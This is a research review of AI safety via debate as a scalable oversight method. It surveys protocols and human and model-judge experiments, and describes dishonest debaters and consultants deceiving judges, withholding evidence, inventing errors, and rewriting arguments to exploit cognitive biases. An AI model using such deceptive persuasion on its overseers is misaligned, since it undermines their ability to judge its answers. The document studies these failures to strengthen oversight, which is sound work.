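### Who loses when nobody finds a flaw

If a robust argument can make up for a critic who doesn't know where the flaw is, the judge may not need a critic. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) let Alice present her work directly to the judge. They are concerned that debate requires two equally capable models and a reason for one of them to be truthful. Their main protocols cover computations whose result doesn't change if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong.

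Suppose Alice's result would still be correct if up to 10 per cent of her recorded answers were wrong. If the result is false, more than 10 per cent of them must be wrong, and a judge who checks 30 at random will find a mistake about 96 per cent of the time. Alice could try to change her record after learning which answers the judge wants to see. In one version, she guards against this by first sending a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole record, which commits her to its contents. She also has to prove that she asked the right questions and drew the right conclusion from the answers.

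Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no such method can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer being correct, the judge has to check them all. These methods also need a fixed description of the whole computation at the start. So Bob is still useful when Alice invents her sub-claims during the debate, or when some sub-claims matter more than others and random checks should concentrate on those.

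The table compares what each method requires and what happens when nobody finds a flaw.

| Method | What Alice must do | What Bob must do | Result if nobody finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recursive debate | Split each disputed claim | Pick a false sub-claim every time | Alice wins |
| Rejecting unchecked arguments | Have the judge check every step | Nothing | Alice loses |
| Doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Write out every step with an accurate probability | Stop at one inaccurate probability | Alice's answer stands |
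| Prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Split claims robustly and find errors in Bob's estimates | Give estimates that Alice cannot fault | Bob has the advantage |
| Sensitivity protocol, Li and colleagues | Give a robust argument and correct answers | Show that the argument is fragile, or pick a sub-claim by its weight | Alice wins, after enough repetitions |
| No critic, Chen and colleagues | Commit to a robust record before the judge checks it | Bob takes no part | Alice's answer stands |

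A default in Alice's favour is safe when somebody would probably have found a flaw if there had been one. Complete records and robust arguments both make this more likely. Mathematical proofs are fragile, but a computer can often check them step by step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest that debaters supply proofs of mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

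Some correct answers might have neither a formal proof nor a robust argument. In an example from Christiano that Barnes mentions, a model that has learned a language only from untranslated text might translate a sentence correctly but have no short, stable argument that the translation is right. To find out how common such cases are, Jacob Pfau, another participant in the discussion, proposed asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof, so a dishonest debater could show the judge a different but valid one. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence for that would look like.

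## Experiments with human judges

The proofs assume that debaters play as well as possible and that judges follow the rules, but people do neither reliably. In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI ran debates between people, hoping that a judge who didn't know the subject would pick the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Barnes and colleagues report that their early debates didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

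### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

One person defended the correct answer honestly, and another defended a worse one. The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who read finished transcripts. The researchers worried that these workers were rushing, so they switched to more careful judges who could talk to the debaters. Later they ran most debates within the team and its contractors.

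The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. The researchers preferred questions that debaters could answer by understanding the problem. A question about slinkies caused trouble because videos showed what the toy does, but none of the debaters could easily explain why. Avoiding such questions made sense for a study of reasoning, but it left out the simplest kind of external critique, which is showing the judge what happens.

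In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or complained that they were too vague to answer. Judges lost track of which objections a debater had dealt with. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating slightly different versions of their best points.

Dishonest debaters also gained control of the framing, often by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true. An honest debater who could only attack this account seemed to do worse than one who had put forward their own. A critic with no duty to build a case may therefore be at a disadvantage, since the judge may prefer a complete explanation to a list of complaints about it.

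The researchers responded by giving both debaters the same duties. In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede an objection, which adds it to their own argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. At the end, the judge decides whether the last disputed claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection attached.

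In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater claimed that the tub overflows when the trapped air escapes. Under the new rules, the honest debater has to explain why the water level stays the same, rather than just call this claim confused. They could say, for instance, that a floating object displaces its own weight of water and that losing the air hardly changes that weight. They can then object that the total displacement does not increase. If the dishonest debater concedes this, nothing supports the overflow claim. If they challenge it, the next round is only about total displacement, and the honest debater has to argue for the objection.

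Each side therefore has a burden of production for its own account and for any objection that the other side challenges. The default favors whoever made the argument, because an argument stands if nobody can show a flaw in it. For example, Barnes argued both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The honest side had a short argument that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the honest side couldn't find the mistake in the dishonest side's argument, which relied on Bernoulli's principle (that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster).

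The honest side had a good external critique of the conclusion but couldn't say which step was wrong. The researchers didn't want the judge to settle this by weighing the two arguments as wholes, because they expected this to fail on subjects the judge didn't understand. Requiring critics to identify the faulty step keeps the judge's task small, but it can exclude the best available evidence that an answer is wrong.

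The researchers also doubted their instruction that, if a debate ended with every objection conceded, the judge should assume that the objections were probably valid and that no other obvious ones existed. A debater with a 10 per cent chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, and the opponent may concede a weak objection if contesting it is riskier. The researchers gave no accuracy rate for the revised rules, and ambiguous wording remained a problem until they added cross-examination.

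### Excerpts, arguments and rebuttals

Later researchers replaced physics with stories, which let them control what the judge could see. Most used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and chose up to three short excerpts as evidence. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could open the whole story and click on an excerpt to see it in context.

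Judges who saw the excerpts did better than those who had only the story, and judges who saw the excerpts without the arguments were the most accurate. A quarter of the judges who answered a follow-up survey said they distrusted the arguments. The experiment is good evidence that checkable text helps a hurried judge, but weak evidence about critique, because the writers worked independently and never replied to each other.

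*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals to the earlier experiment. Ten professional writers each attacked arguments from that experiment, citing more excerpts. Sixteen judges, the better-performing half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each decision. They did about as well without arguments as with arguments and rebuttals.

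This experiment also came close to varying the standard of proof. At first the scoring made it worthwhile for judges to answer when they were at least 60 per cent sure, and to abstain otherwise. The judges were overconfident, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75 per cent. The table gives the results for judges who had read both the arguments and the rebuttals.

| Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
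|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the higher standard, judges gave about seven fewer wrong answers and about seven fewer right ones per hundred questions. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. The change in accuracy on the questions judges answered was not statistically significant. The researchers raised the threshold partway through instead of randomly assigning judges to a threshold, so practice may account for some of the difference.

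### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from judges, because judges who could skim it might not need the debaters. Nineteen people at New York University, most of them competitive debaters, took turns debating and judging. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the software highlighted text that matched the story exactly. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and took a small point penalty for continuing.

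Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. By the end of a debate, they had seen 3.5 per cent of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges did about equally well with debate (78 per cent) and consultancy (80 per cent). GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and was poor at defending wrong answers.

The certified quotations supplied external evidence, but they alone don't explain debate's advantage, since human consultants quoted more text per round than human debaters did. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters' own claims became more believable because an opponent had the chance to refute them and didn't.

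The judges could also decide what each side had to prove. One debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold weapons to some Cubans. The dishonest debater said Pashkov wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans, and quoted him as favouring "any disturbance close to the United States". The judge gave this answer a probability of 70 per cent. The honest debater said Pashkov was setting the Cubans up to take the blame for his own scheme, and the judge replied that proof of this would win the debate. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge then gave the honest side 99 per cent, noting that the other debater hadn't contested this evidence.

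The judge in this debate set a burden of production, accepted an external critique as meeting it, and then treated silence as a concession. Other judges could use different rules, so the experiment can't show whether these were good ones. The researchers discuss two possible defaults. A cautious judge could decide for a side only if that side had proved its case. If debaters were skilled enough, the judge could instead treat an opponent's failure to refute a claim as proof of it. The researchers expected judges to move towards the second default as debaters improved, but didn't compare the two.

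Judges were also not told to rule against anyone who had lied, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. They still usually voted against a debater caught in an obvious lie. This habit could backfire, and at least one honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

### Checked quotations and AI debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used AI debaters throughout. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive. A program marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified ones. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The researchers also used AI judges.

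| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues tested the AI judge again without the quotations, and its accuracy fell because a debater with a wrong answer could lie more easily. When they kept the quotations and removed the arguments, the judge was more accurate than when it had both. Of the 16 human judges who returned a questionnaire, 81 per cent said they relied mostly on quotations.

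This is the most direct evidence for external critique, although it compares quoted text with argument in general, not specifically with exposing contradictions. It also fits the worry that a careful liar can survive internal critique. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell it was invented.

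Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to the judges' accuracy, so being able to tell a debater what to prove gave them no measurable benefit in these debates. A higher standard of proof did seem useful. In debates without questions, accepting only verdicts from judges who were at least 75 per cent confident would have kept 65 per cent of the verdicts, and 94 per cent of those were right.

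Making the AI debaters more persuasive also made the AI judge more accurate, because the honest side improved more than the dishonest side. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. However, the judge favoured longer arguments, sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite its instructions, and could change its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

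Both teams read the human judges' mistakes and labelled the causes. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts with each cause. One verdict could have several causes, and a dash means the team reported no figure.

| Cause | Debate, Michael and colleagues | Consultancy, Michael and colleagues | Debate, Khan and colleagues | Consultancy, Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52 | – | 74 |
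| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 46 | 20 | 67 | 13 |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38 | 20 | 25 | 11 |
| Honest debater did not answer the opponent properly | 21 | 0 | 26 | – |
| Quotations could not easily show the correct answer | – | – | 26 | 5 |
| Honest side said something false and was exposed | 8 | 4 | – | – |

In consultancy, the judge has to find out what the consultant is hiding. Michael and colleagues' judges developed ways to do this, such as asking the consultant to explain surrounding passages to try to force a contradiction, but dishonest human consultants still deceived them 40 per cent of the time. In debate, an opponent who knows the story can quote the missing passage. This suggests that looking for contradictions is a poor substitute for contrary evidence when the liar is skilled, although the judges could also use other methods.

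GPT-4 was less skilled at arguing for wrong answers. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74 per cent if it defended the right one. Judges took a clumsy lie as a clear sign that the answer was wrong, but when they found no lie, they wondered whether they had missed something.

In debate, most of the problems were on the honest side. A rule that treats silence as concession is dangerous if honest debaters often fail to answer or overlook their best quotation. Requiring proof by quotation would increase false rejections, because in about a quarter of Khan and colleagues' wrong debate verdicts, quotations could not easily show the correct answer.

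A simpler remedy for some of the judges' errors is to require one more round once the judge is ready to decide. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the losing debater had no chance to answer the reasoning behind the verdict.

Neither team had a category for contradictions that judges overlooked or took too seriously. The labels therefore can't show how often internal critique misled a judge.

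### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people are more likely to have strong views than on an obscure science fiction story. They chose 121 claims about the disease that scientific papers supported or contradicted. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted mainstream scientific views about the disease and half of whom were sceptical. Two copies of GPT-4o argued in each debate and one in each consultancy, using and citing reference sources. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

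| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but debate improved their accuracy by only 7 points. Much of the gap arose because consultants made them less accurate. Mainstream judges who started with the correct answer kept it only 39.5 per cent of the time when a consultant argued against it. Sceptical judges improved under both methods, and the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

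Rahman and colleagues also had two AI models label the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. Both models detected conflicting evidence in 67 per cent of debates, but inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7 or 8 per cent. In consultancies, they detected conflicting evidence in 43 to 56 per cent and inconsistencies or fallacies in 0 to 3 per cent. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to counting external and internal critiques, but the categories match only roughly, because a fallacy need not be a contradiction. Debaters also have good reason to prefer evidence when they have scientific sources and only three rounds in which to catch an opponent in an inconsistency. The counts don't measure which strategies changed anyone's mind.

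In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a larger comparison of human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life". Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human participants were split across five conditions, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so they couldn't learn from earlier ones.

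Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate, a statistically significant change. In consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which was not significant. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate condition and 80 in the consultancy condition. With groups this small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that debate improved judges' accuracy is stronger than the evidence that it worked better than consultancy.

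The results for AI judges varied more than the title suggests. The researchers tested some models without added beliefs and gave others a true or false general belief in their instructions.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
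| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an assigned belief | 50.3% | 60.1% | Yes |
| GPT-4o, with an assigned belief | 53.8% | 60.9% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with an assigned belief | 52.3% | 50.8% | No |

Even after its score fell, Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief was much more accurate than the people. It had probably learned many of the facts in training, so debate could add little. Assigned beliefs create a different problem, because models were instructed to respond from a given point of view but to revise it for good reasons. A model that kept its false belief may only have been role-playing.

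Carro and colleagues required every debater and consultant to follow a coherent line of argument that matched an assigned general position, to stop honest-minded models from drifting towards agreement while using different words. This consistency rule applied in every condition, so the experiment did not isolate its effect. The debaters also had no hidden document to quote from, so judges had less to check than in the experiments with stories. That may be one reason why judges' confidence was a weaker guide to their accuracy. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75 per cent confidence raised people's accuracy from 61 to 74 per cent across the debate and group-discussion conditions, well short of the 94 per cent in Khan and colleagues' debates.

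### Testing the rules themselves

None of these experiments directly compared burden rules, and none compared debates limited to internal critique with debates limited to external critique. Most compared debate with consultancy. Adding an opponent simultaneously gives the judge contrary evidence, rebuttals and a chance to notice which points go unanswered. If accuracy improves, the comparison can't show which of these was responsible, or whether a different default verdict would have improved it further.

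A direct test would keep the questions and debaters the same and change one rule at a time. To test the burden of proof, researchers could tell some judges to decide against the proposer when in doubt and others to decide against the critic. To compare internal and external critique, they could let some debaters cite only their opponent's statements and others only verified quotations. Correct and incorrect proposals should be equally common, because a default against the proposer will look better than it is if most proposals are wrong.

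Such a test would need about 250 independent verdicts under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 74 and 84 per cent accuracy, the figures Michael and colleagues found for consultancy and debate. Debaters would also need time to adapt to each rule.

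## Experiments with language models as judges

Comparing rules takes hundreds of verdicts, and language models supply them far more cheaply than people do. Elasky and colleagues estimate that they spent about $58 on 976 debates about programming problems, not counting the cost of the solutions being debated. Model judges are also worth studying in their own right, because training debaters takes more verdicts than people could reasonably give.

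An early example is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. Weaker models judged debates between stronger ones about mathematics, programming, logic and images. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had at most a small advantage over consultancy, and extra turns didn't help.

The same researchers introduced "open debate", in which one debater chooses an answer and the other must oppose it, even if it is correct. The judge must pick one of the two answers, so its own leaning is the default verdict.

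### A critic who may agree

In the proposer–critic debates that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal published in May 2026, the critic also chooses its side. The debaters then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model that can read the whole task judges whether the proposer's solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems, whose solutions hidden tests could check, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

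Simple accuracy would have been misleading here. With the larger Qwen models, about 74 of every 100 programs were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 74 per cent of the time without catching a single wrong program. The researchers therefore calculated a score called F1 for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

F1 = 2c/(2c + a + r),

where c is the number of times the judge rightly gave that verdict, a is the number of false acceptances and r is the number of false rejections. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.85 for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.42.

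In open-role consultancy, the Qwen judge accepted 16 of the 26 wrong programs and rejected three or four of the right ones, for a macro-F1 of about 0.69. In debate it accepted about nine wrong programs, and its macro-F1 rose to 0.83.

The table shows how the results changed from consultancy to debate. The errors are percentages of all verdicts. The last column gives the percentage of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own.

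| Debaters / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | False acceptances | False rejections | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 88 → 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 100 → 100 |
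| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | 67 → 53 |

Debate helped the first three pairings and had no measurable effect on the other two. Nearly all the improvement came from fewer false acceptances.

One-sided argument made the Opus judge more inclined to accept the proposed grid. When the judge saw only the grid, 16 per cent of its verdicts were false acceptances and 21 per cent were false rejections. After a consultant defended the grid, false rejections almost disappeared, but false acceptances rose to 28 per cent. Adding a critic reduced false acceptances to 18.5 per cent, and false rejections stayed rare.

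### Claims to check or testimony to summarize

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. The judges that gained nothing mostly summarized what each side had said and then believed one of them without checking its claims.

In one problem, a program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program attempted any total from n upwards, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When the Qwen judge was given only the program, it repeated the examples from the problem statement, added one trivial case and accepted the program. After the critic pointed out the lower limit, the judge rederived the limit and tried a case neither debater had mentioned, with three nodes and a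 total of 3. The program built a tree with a total of 5, so the judge rejected it.

The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. A program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but misreported the output as 0. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1. There was no such rule, but the judge accepted the program with 99 per cent confidence.

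Both critics used external critique, because they tested the program against the problem statement rather than against the proposer's other remarks. The critic in a published puzzle transcript did the same. It objected to the proposer's grid because the grid contained the input more than once, but later dropped the point. The judge checked it anyway, found that the input appeared only once in each of the five example outputs, and rejected the grid. A judge who counted only the objections that the critic still defended at the end would have ignored the one that decided the outcome.

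Five pairings are too few to establish a general law. The same two pairings failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one condition holds. Another model, Claude Opus, labeled which judges had checked their verdicts, and nobody compared its labels with a person's. A further test does support the first condition. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the stronger model that had played the debaters, consultancy improved so much that debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

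### A lenient default and a high standard of proof

The instructions for judging programs are unusually explicit about the burden of proof. The judge needs a specific input and a step-by-step trace showing that the output is wrong before it can reject a program, which puts a demanding burden of production on the critic. It must check at least one non-trivial example before accepting a program. If it is still in doubt, it should lean towards accepting, so the default favours the proposer.

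Elasky and colleagues also had the judges reread the same transcripts without these rules. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.77 in consultancy but hardly changed in debate. The gpt-oss judge's macro-F1 in debate fell from 0.79 to 0.73, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in a format that the software couldn't read.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing burden rules, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The researchers removed an instruction to work through an example at the same time as a warning that proposers' defences may be biased. The warning favours the critic and the default favours the proposer, so their effects may have partly cancelled out.

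One transcript shows how a high standard of proof can fail. Both debaters said, correctly, that a program was correct, but the judge looked for a failing input anyway. It rejected the program for overwriting the last item in a list, which the line just above the one it quoted prevents. The judge met the requirement to trace an error by inventing one. Critics also invented errors. On programs, between 3 and 11 per cent of critics' decisions were false objections to correct solutions, compared with less than 2 per cent on puzzles, where a made-up rule has to fit several visible examples.

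External critique also needs a reliable reference. In earlier debates that Elasky and colleagues ran on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges seemed to accept 90 per cent of the wrong programs after debate and 30 per cent without it. The team traced much of this to unclear tasks and faulty tests. One test required three files with the same name in one folder, which no real filesystem allows, so it failed correct programs. An automated review found at least one problem in 57 per cent of the tasks.

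### Rebuttals, and two objections

Rebuttals did not measurably improve the judge's accuracy. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the weakest pairing, rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, without improving macro-F1. For labelling answers, a single independent critique can therefore replace a full debate and takes less computation. Rebuttals might still be useful in training, where debaters can learn from the replies they receive, but the experiment didn't involve training.

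Another debate researcher objected that a critic who is free to agree is closer to an elaborate grading system than to an opponent. On this view, oversight has to work when an AI system is trying to win with a wrong answer, so experiments should include such a system. The objection is a good reason not to treat the study as a test of safety against dishonest models, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that a judge labels answers more accurately with a capable critic's help.

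Elasky and colleagues point out a separate weakness in the consultancy baseline, where the original instructions made the Qwen judge too ready to overrule correct proposers. With the simpler instructions, debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they consider the lower figure more reliable.

The same researcher also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate just because debate leads to a more even mix of verdicts. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess at random. If one says "correct" half the time and the other says it 90 per cent of the time, both will be right half the time, but their macro-F1 scores will be 0.50 and 0.40. This is a defect in the measure, but it can't explain the main result, because ordinary error rates also fell, from 19.5 to 12.1 per cent with Qwen, from 19.2 to 8.3 with Gemini and from 30.3 to 19.3 with Opus.

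### Imitating training by choosing the best of many attempts

Training rewards whatever wins, so a rule that works for untrained debaters may fail once they adapt to it. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment published a way to study this with less compute. Instead of training a model, the group samples many solutions and selects those that the judge scores most highly, a method called best-of-n selection.

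For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge then gave the probability that the solution was correct. If the N solutions are ranked from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest), the chance that the best of n random draws is the solution with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has an 18 per cent chance of being selected in ten draws, compared with 2 per cent in a single draw. For the critic, selection instead favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. Increasing n for one side simulates training that side harder.

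The experiments measure success by whether the selected solution is correct, since training is meant to produce a better proposer. The main test used 28 difficult questions about programs, ARC puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean. On the programming questions, selecting solutions that the judge liked made the proposer win more often but give fewer correct answers. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Letting the proposer reply to the critic improved accuracy further on programs and puzzles. On Lean proofs, the reply raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so speaking last helped it defend bad proofs.

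Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference overall. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but picking the most damaging one added little in most cases. The group warns that its questions may have been too easy, or the selection too weak, for a stronger critic to matter. Selection also can't reproduce a trick that a model learns on one question and then uses on others.

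In these debates, the critic must never concede, and neither may the proposer in its reply. The critic should give a failing input if it can, but it may attack without one. The judge has no stated standard of proof. Its probability serves as the score, so doubt leads to a middling reward rather than a win for either side.

The transcripts again show the value of external critique. One program used a formula for the average number of steps in a random walk. A weak critique checked several small cases and found no error, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. A stronger critique found a case where the formula gives 6 and claimed that the right answer was 4, and the judge lowered its estimate to zero. The formula does fail in this case, so the verdict was right, but the judge relied on a miscalculation. The right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one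 end of a three-point line and getting from there to the other end takes four more steps on average.

These experiments can't show whether critics gain by saving objections for the last turn, because each critic speaks only once. The evidence that critics do this still comes from the MATS researchers' report on critics trained by reinforcement learning.

### Debaters who may change their minds

Debaters can also be wrong in good faith. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models gave different answers and one was right. In standard debate, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In "disagreement resolution", the models looked for the point on which their disagreement depended, and either could adopt the other's answer after each turn.

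| Procedure | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Standard debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant, without a judge | 64.6% |

The table averages results over two weak judges, two pairs of consultants and three sets of questions. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations. But reading two separate opinions also beat debate on average, and trusting the better consultant would have beaten every other method.

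The judge contributed very little. The consultants nearly always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. In practice, the consultants' agreed answer is the default verdict, and neither has to persuade the judge. This suits a judge who can't follow the subject, but with stronger judges, standard debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

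The method therefore depends on whether models concede for good reasons. Jiang and colleagues count how often each model kept or changed a right or wrong answer at each turn. By their figures, GPT-4o gave up right answers 86 per cent of the time and wrong answers 87 per cent of the time, so its concessions were almost no evidence of which answer was right. Kimi K2 was more selective and gave up right answers 27 per cent of the time and wrong ones 48 per cent. On the hardest questions, the pair that included GPT-4o scored about 38 per cent after discussion, compared with about 57 per cent when the judge read the two models' separate opinions.

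A dishonest consultant could exploit this by never conceding, and Jiang and colleagues assume that consultants are generally reliable. Their accuracy figures also can't show which kind of critique worked, because a disagreement can come from a disputed fact or a faulty step in the reasoning. It might be better to let debaters concede but require the judge to check the agreed answer before accepting it.

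### Arguing against one's own belief

The hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie doesn't apply to a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether belief matters, using moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer. They treated an answer as a model's belief if the model kept to it when they reworded the question. All four models kept to their answers on 145 of the 300 questions.

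All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But another model, GPT-5-chat, rated the arguments they made against their beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A judge who rewards clarity and relevance could therefore favour a debater who is arguing against its own beliefs.

Sincere debaters may also have won more often because the judge already shared their views. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a given question in about 85 per cent of debates, whoever argued for it. The experiment set no default verdict, and the judge's prior opinion probably served as one.

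When the researchers described a judge whose views opposed the models' own, the models also often chose to defend the judge's view instead. In any format that lets the proposer choose its answer, the proposer may repeat the judge's known opinions.

### How far presentation can move a judge

Presentation can sway human judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) generated debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four biases in human judgement, sometimes for the guilty suspect and sometimes for an innocent one. Six models screened the debates, and 369 people then judged one debate each.

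The rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually. If two suspects would otherwise have been equally likely to win, the altered side would win about 59 verdicts in 100. The figure probably overstates the effect of ordinary persuasive writing, because the researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting had already swayed at least one model.

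Each side had to support its own accusation, and participants had to choose a suspect, so neither side had a default in its favour. Participants who cited physical evidence for their choice were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. This is consistent with the advantage of external evidence in other experiments, although careful judges may simply have been more likely to cite such evidence. Of the 88 people who correctly identified the altered side, 48 per cent voted for it, compared with 63 per cent of the others.

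### The last word and its remedies

The evidence on speaking order is inconsistent. The 2024 study found no significant difference between debates where the two sides spoke in turn and debates where they spoke simultaneously. In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, the second speaker won more often than chance in five of six match-ups between models. But people in Liu and colleagues' study chose the first speaker about 60 per cent of the time. They were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second.

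Both order effects could have causes other than speaking order. In the 2025 debates, one model picked its side after reading about a judge with strong views, though the real judge was not instructed to hold them. The other model got the remaining side, which may sometimes have been easier to defend. In the detective debates, the guilty suspect's accuser always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain the gap. Designers should measure the order effect for their particular judge rather than assume the last speaker has the advantage.

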